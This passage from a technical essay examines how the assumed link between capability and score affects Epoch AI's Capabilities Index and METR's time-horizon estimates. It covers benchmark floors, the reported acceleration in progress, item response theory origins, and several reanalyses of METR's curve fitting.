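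Ho and colleagues didn't report the models' capabilities under the clipped line. So we don't know whether it would give the same rate of progress as the sigmoid, even though the two links predict scores about equally well.

### Guessing and faulty questions

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that guessing and faulty questions can change a test's floor and ceiling, but their formula always runs from 0% to 100%. On WinoGrande, their reference benchmark, each question has two options, so guessing earns 50%. The formula predicts 50% for a model with a capability of 0 and a score below chance for any weaker model.

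Ignoring a test's floor also distorts the estimated distance between models. Suppose three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on a test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 94%, limits similar to MMLU's. The table compares their ordinary logits with logits adjusted for both limits.

| Score | Ordinary logit | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | -0.85 | -2.55 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.79 |

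The two steps between models are almost equal with the adjustment, at 2.6 and 2.8, but without it the lower step is 1.3 and the upper one is 1.8. Changing the benchmark's slope stretches both steps by the same factor, so it cannot correct the imbalance. The ordinary formula therefore makes progress near the floor look too small compared with progress higher up.

### Benchmarks that nearly every model fails

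The sigmoid link affects very hard benchmarks most. Ho and colleagues believe they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models were still on the flat part of the curve.

Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.2 score 1% and 2% on a new benchmark. Each link can fit both scores exactly, but the links imply very different capabilities for a score of 50%. The last column assumes that frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

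| Link | Capability needed for 50% | Years after the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.3 | 2 |
| Normal-curve | 3.7 | 3 |
| Clipped linear | 11.8 | 17 |

The clipped line's forecast is implausible given how quickly scores on other benchmarks rose once models began to improve. This is a practical reason to forecast with a curved link, and it depends on earlier benchmarks having been S-shaped. The logistic forecast is still sensitive to small differences in early scores. If the first model had scored 1.5% instead of 1%, reaching 50% would require a capability of 4.9, and the wait would be almost five years.

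### One capability or several

The two-benchmark test works only if both benchmarks measure the same capability. If the logits form a bent line, the link may be wrong, or some models may be specialised. Ho and colleagues found clear signs of specialisation. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their formula predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. They considered this weak evidence that Anthropic had focused more on code and Google more on images.

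Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how many capabilities a set of scores reflects. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard and looked for a few underlying factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

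Kearns compared raw scores with scores transformed to account for guessing:

$$\ln\frac{s - c}{1 - s}$$

Here s is the score and c is the share a model would get right by guessing. A straight-line model of the transformed scores is equivalent to a logistic link with a floor. Kearns also tried adding the number of parameters as a cause of capability. The table gives RMSEA, a measure of error (lower is better), and the largest factors' shares of the variation the tests have in common.

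| Scores | Includes model size | RMSEA | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The transformed scores gave the better fit, which favours a logistic link with a floor over a straight line. This evidence is limited because transforming the scores changes the data being fitted. Kearns notes that the likelihoods therefore cannot be compared, and relies on general measures of fit instead.

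The factors matter more for Epoch AI's scale. With raw scores, one factor dominated, which would suit a single measure of capability. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size. But the transformed scores gave nearly the same three factors with or without model size, so changing the link probably did more to break up the dominant factor than including model size did. The number of capabilities researchers find can depend on the link they choose.

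The three factors also began to rise at different model sizes. The first to rise was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks that involve tracking several steps. A single capability score would blend these skills, and its growth would depend partly on which of them the benchmarks test. Still, all three factors rose with model size, and every pair of tasks was positively correlated. A general scale can therefore be a useful summary even if it doesn't measure one real quantity.

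### Is the growth of capability really linear?

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rises roughly linearly over time, even though their method doesn't use release dates. But the assumed link between capability and score determines how much capability each gain in score represents, so a different link could change the shape of the trend.

To compare the links, we can measure capability in steps, where one step is the increase that raises a score from 50% to 90%. A score of 99% is 2.1 steps above 50% under the logistic link, 1.8 under the normal-curve link, and 1.2 under the clipped line. The links differ much less for a score of 70%, which is 0.4 to 0.5 steps above 50%.

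A long trend is less sensitive to the link than these figures suggest. If new benchmarks are introduced before old ones saturate, most models have some scores in the middle range, where the links nearly agree. When each benchmark reaches 90% just as the next one reaches 50%, every symmetrical link gives equal steps between benchmarks. The trend could therefore stay straight under a different link, even if the gaps between neighbouring models changed noticeably. This holds only if the links for different benchmarks have the same basic shape. If tests from one period have floors and later tests do not, the distortion can build up along the scale.

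The other checks by Ho and colleagues do not settle this, because they all keep the logistic link. The team refitted the scale to 100 random selections of benchmarks and got a median growth rate of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate. Including models from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers had reported in their own publications with those the developers had left out. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar gaps. These checks show that the growth rate doesn't depend on a few tests.

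Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a family of models, then estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.4 units of capability in the first two generations and 0.3 in the third. Each generation had only four models, too few to detect a slight curve in the relationship.

Researchers also risk counting the same evidence twice. If scores follow a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, a logistic link will turn them into a straight line. A researcher who chose the link because the scores were S-shaped cannot then treat that line as independent evidence that capability is linear in log compute.

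A comparison with METR's time horizons provides some outside evidence. Ho and colleagues used 60% of the models that had both measurements to fit a formula for converting capability into a time horizon:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

On the other 40%, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, in line with METR's estimate, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's original 137. This suggests that equal gains in capability roughly correspond to equal percentage increases in the length of tasks a model can do. This result supports the scale's spacing better than the fit to benchmarks does, but only if multiplying task length by the same factor always represents an equal improvement, which is another convention.

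### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Its scores are easier to read than the original study's because the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive wherever it occurs. Under the logistic link, equal gains on the scale multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If that factor is 8, odds of 1 to 1 (a score of 50%) become 8 to 1 (89%). The scale is linear in this sense because of the choice of link. A clipped linear link would instead define equal gains as equal increases in percentage points.

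The factor also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A 10-point ECI gain multiplies the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a slope of 0.21, and by about 2 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

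Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index. Its profile *Alexander Barry* dates the report on the change to 4 November 2026. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. The link is still logistic, with no term for a floor or ceiling. Epoch AI mentions normalising scores at one stage but doesn't explain whether this corrects for guessing.

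The new method also changes the assumed noise in each score. It expects the noise to shrink near 0% and 100%, in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where μ is the predicted score. This is sensible, since a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. But it gives more influence to scores at the ends of the curve. A score's influence on estimated capability depends roughly on the square of the curve's steepness divided by the variance of the noise. With constant noise, a score of 99% has about 1/640 of the influence of a score of 50%. Under the new assumption, it has about 1/25. The shape of the link near its limits therefore matters more than before.

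Epoch AI reduces this problem by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but it keeps all of those models' other scores, including those near 0% or 100%. It also limits scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%, because the beta distribution it uses to model noise cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%.

Recent models have moved towards the upper ends of many curves. In September 2026, before the change of method, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 on the ECI. With the slopes in Epoch's example, the formula predicts that a model at 167 would score about 99% on ARC-AGI and 85% on WeirdML. A further 5 ECI points would raise the ARC-AGI score by less than one point and the WeirdML score by about four. ARC-AGI is therefore of little use for measuring how far a model is above 167, and the estimate has to rely on harder or more varied tests. A flawed question that lowers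 a strong model's ARC-AGI score by one point could also make the model look substantially less capable.

### The reported acceleration

The choice of link matters most for claims about changes in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to frontier capability and estimated from the data where they met. The slope rose from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards, a factor of 1.95, which was just below the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

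When they simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method to identify possible accelerations for further study. They varied the noise and the number of models that accelerated in their simulations, but did not test what happens when the link is wrong.

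Leaving the floor out of the model could create part of the apparent acceleration. In the three-model example, progress was almost steady after adjusting for guessing and faulty questions, but with ordinary logits the upper step was 43% larger than the lower one. Many older benchmarks in the dataset are multiple choice, while newer ones often require a model to write code or find an answer itself. Early progress near the floors of the older tests could therefore look too slow compared with later progress. The effect may be much smaller in the full dataset, which contains many overlapping tests, and it could differ between benchmarks.

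METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that their growth sped up by a factor of about 1.75, which they consider similar to the acceleration they found with their own measure. This agreement makes it less likely that the logistic link created the whole change, because METR measures task length rather than combining benchmark scores. But the two measures are not fully independent, since both depend on which tasks researchers choose and how developers train models for such tasks.

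The timing of the break leaves its cause uncertain. The estimated date is about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but all the later models that advanced the frontier were reasoning models. Because the record is noisy, the estimate could easily be off by several months.

Refitting the index would be a more direct test. Epoch AI could give each benchmark its known guessing floor and an estimated ceiling, then repeat the analysis with logistic, normal-curve and clipped linear links. If the acceleration kept roughly the same size and date under every link, the choice of link would no longer be a serious objection to it. If it shrank under some links, the reported acceleration would depend partly on an assumption unconfirmed by the scores.

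## Testing the logistic curve on individual tasks

Epoch AI fits its scale to average scores, which don't show how success changes from easy questions to hard ones. METR records whether each model solves each task and how long the task takes a person, which allows a more direct check. If the logistic curve is right, a model's success rate should follow the curve downward as tasks get longer.

### From the normal curve to the logistic

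The logistic link comes from research on school and aptitude tests, which first used the normal-curve link. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a simpler rule, in which the odds of a right answer equal the person's ability divided by the question's difficulty. A person with an ability of 6 has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 2. If θ and d are the logarithms of ability and difficulty, the probability of a right answer is a logistic function of θ - d.

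Rasch's rule assumes that all questions separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, doubted this. In data from 3,805 people on five tests, the correlation between success on one question and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even without the most extreme tenth of the questions. His two-parameter formula, the one given earlier for success on a single question, therefore has a separate slope, a, for each question. For multiple-choice questions, he added a floor c, the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly:

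$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

When c is zero, this becomes the two-parameter formula. Van der Linden notes in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* that estimates of c are usually slightly below the value for random guessing.

Birnbaum described the logistic as a "mathematically convenient, close approximation" to the normal curve. It is convenient mainly because it simplifies scoring. Under the two-parameter formula, the sum of the slopes of the questions a person got right contains all the information about ability in that person's answers. Under Rasch's version, the number of right answers is enough. The normal curve has no such shortcut, which mattered when computers were slow.

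If we multiply θ - d by 1.7 in the logistic, it never differs from the normal curve by more than one percentage point. Near a success rate of 70%, we would need about 2,000 answers to reduce the chance error to that size. According to van der Linden, the ability scale is arbitrary, so test researchers' old belief that the normal curve gave ability equal units is a relic.

Birnbaum also saw that one question, like one benchmark, is not enough to determine how the chance of success depends on ability, because we can rescale ability to fit any rising curve. METR's horizontal axis is the time humans take to complete a task, which we can't rescale to improve the fit, so we can test the shape of its curve even for a single AI model.

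### How METR reads off a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes success logistic in the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model from about eight attempts per task. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t, which is Rasch's rule with ability and difficulty both measured in minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute one.

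Unlike most test research, METR's formula bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it instead of on the pattern of answers, and it gives a slope to each AI model instead of to each question. The formula also has no minimum success rate to account for guessing, although METR's shortest tasks include some multiple-choice questions.

The 80% horizon depends on the slope as well as on h:

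$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β at 0.6, it is a tenth.

The result also depends on the choice of curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially, as 2^(-t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length would square the probability of success. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole attempt. Ord found that the exponential fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic, with one adjustable number per model instead of two, but he did not run a formal statistical comparison.

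The table shows what different curves imply for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Required success rate | Exponential | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 2 seconds |

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of these horizons matches a logistic curve with β = 1, but Ord considered it close enough to the ratio for an exponential curve, given the noise.

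In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind time horizons, wrote that reading both horizons from one curve can make a model's 80% horizon fall when the model gets better at very long tasks. The improvement flattens the fitted curve, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model does no worse on short tasks. Kwa would prefer a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. METR had not used one partly because it had too few tasks to estimate more parameters and partly because it wanted a method readers could easily understand.

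Kwa thinks measuring 99% horizons would require a much larger benchmark, with about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths and almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### The regularisation error and other curves

The error METR corrected in March 2026 was in the slopes of its fitted curves. Its fitting program used regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty grew with β², which made the curves too shallow. A frontier model solves most of METR's tasks, so its 50% point lies near the long end of the range, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The error therefore inflated recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. It tended to lower 50% horizons for weak models, and it lowered 80% horizons for models of all strengths.

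In the analysis that METR published with the correction, Alexander Barry found that failures on easy tasks can have a similar effect. The fitting method penalises each failure by minus the logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. The penalty is 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting method then flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty.

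Barry took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered record was strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One gave all models the same slope. Another capped success at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would affect the fit less. Test researchers once tried a similar cap to allow for careless mistakes, but according to van der Linden it never became popular. Barry also tried a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's exponential by letting the risk of failure rise or fall over a task, and a Cauchy curve, which approaches its limits very slowly. The others included several flexible curves, one of them a spline.

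Estimates for Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of method, varied across reasonable methods by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's standard curve, the alternatives lowered 50% horizon estimates for recent models by up to 35% and raised 80% horizon estimates by up to 100%.

Barry tested how well each curve predicted by repeatedly leaving out a family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the missing results. The logistic with a shared slope did best on both measures of error. METR's standard logistic, the Weibull and one of the flexible curves did almost as well. The test therefore gives no strong reason to abandon the logistic, but estimating a separate slope for every model seems to add more noise than information.

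Errors in the human times matter at least as much as the curve. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. The longest listed times are probably overestimates on average, since some tasks are at the top of the list only because of an error. To correct for these errors, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

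The table gives his results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected figures are approximate because they are worked back from the percentage changes he reported.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
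| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

After the correction, the four 50% horizons are much closer together, which suggests that noisy task lengths caused part of the disagreement between curves. But the correction is very uncertain. For frontier models in general, Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

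The selection of tasks also had a large effect. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, and removing this weighting changed the horizons by less than 10%. But leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop came from removing a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

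### The case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The best-known example of a bad fit comes from *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a forum post by the user shash42. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and these failures lowered the whole curve. For tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, the curve was below the 95% confidence intervals of the observed success rates.

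The logistic curve fits poorly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of zero on tasks of two to four hours is weaker evidence against it than it looks. There were only six such tasks, and most were cybersecurity contests. A logistic curve with the model's reported 50% and 80% horizons predicts about a 26% chance of success on a task of nearly three hours. If the model either always solves a task or always fails it, it would fail six independent tasks about 17% of the time. Tasks of the same type are not independent, which makes six failures more likely. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on cybersecurity, but gives no direct evidence.

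The post's broader objection is that the logistic curve might be producing METR's exponential trend. The post recovers the trend using only each model's overall success rate, the task lengths and a fixed slope, ignoring which tasks each model solved.

A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give the same result, and showed that fitting a straight line in the logarithm of time also produces an exponential trend. Another commenter had re-estimated the horizons without assuming any overall shape. For each task length on a fine grid, the commenter estimated the success rate from tasks of similar length, then kept every length at which the true rate could plausibly be 50%. The trend was similar, but the confidence intervals were somewhat wider. The logistic fit is more precise because it also uses tasks far from the 50% point, so the reliability of that extra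 precision depends on how accurate the assumed shape is. The post's author came to think that the choice of the logistic probably didn't matter for the trend.

The logarithm of time matters much more. METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each extra 6 percentage points in the overall success rate would double the horizon, whatever link function was used. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, although Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. On a plot of raw scores, the same progress would look like a modest, steady rise. The exponential growth is in the time tasks take humans, so it is only as meaningful as that time is as a measure of difficulty.

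### The October 2026 reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that measure. They are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, and reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They kept the logistic link but no longer assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \alpha - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

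Here α is an AI model's ability, β is a slope, and f is a flexible rising curve that converts human time into difficulty. All the models share the same β and f. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to the shared-slope logistic that did best in Barry's test.

Their second statistical model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and lets tasks in the same family be unusually easy or hard together. It accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, AI models would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

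The curve f was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 20-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 3-minute ones. Changing the link would not remove this flat stretch, because if a model succeeds equally often on two groups of tasks, any rising link will give them the same difficulty. The problem is therefore in how time is converted to difficulty.

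Both of their statistical models predicted left-out results better than the shared-slope logistic on all twelve measures. The measures overlap, so the twelve results are not independent, and for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new 50% horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the fitted curves were nearly identical.

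This means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one on METR's trend requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's figures may therefore work better as a measure of general ability on its tasks than as literal task lengths.

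They list five conditions for a time horizon to measure capability validly and assume three of them: the tasks represent real work, one number is enough for ability and one for difficulty, and human time means the same thing on every task. They tested the other two. Human time predicts difficulty well overall, but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. Equal multiples of time should also be equal steps in difficulty, but they are not in that same range. They warn that the conversion from time to difficulty could bend again beyond 30 hours, and METR's standard curve would not show it. The same question applies to the much longer tasks that METR has since added.

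### The dispute over 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), the Bayesian reanalysis discussed earlier, distinguishes two definitions. A "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard together.

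Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, but half the tasks of that length are 3 units easier on the logit scale and half are 3 units harder. Its chances are then 99% and 17%, an average of only 58%. For the average to reach 80%, the tasks would have to be considerably shorter. The same spread doesn't change the average at 50%, because the chances become 95% and 5%, which still average 50%.

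Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. He first argued that METR computes something close to the typical horizon, which would make its figures far too optimistic for anyone choosing a task at random. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so differences in difficulty already make the slope shallower. Moss then withdrew his description of METR's method, but he doubted that it gives the marginal horizon either.

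A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's results differed because he had included tasks with only an expert's guess at their length when he estimated how much difficulty varies. Errors in those guesses would look like real differences in difficulty. Two reasonable analyses of largely the same results can give 80% horizons that differ more than tenfold, and better human timings would do more to resolve the disagreement than a better link.

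### What a change of curve does to the trend

The long-run trend is much less sensitive to the choice of curve because it covers so many doublings. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew from about 4 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.5 doublings. Lowering only the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate by 35%, the largest reduction Barry found among reasonable curves, would leave 6.9 doublings and lengthen the average doubling time by about 9%. Replacing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR introduced its new task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

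The same 35% matters far more when comparing two successive models. If the newer model appears to have twice the older one's horizon, and a different curve lowers only the newer estimate by 35%, the gain shrinks from 100% to 30%. The newest models' estimates are the most sensitive to the choice of curve, because METR has few tasks long enough for those models to fail.
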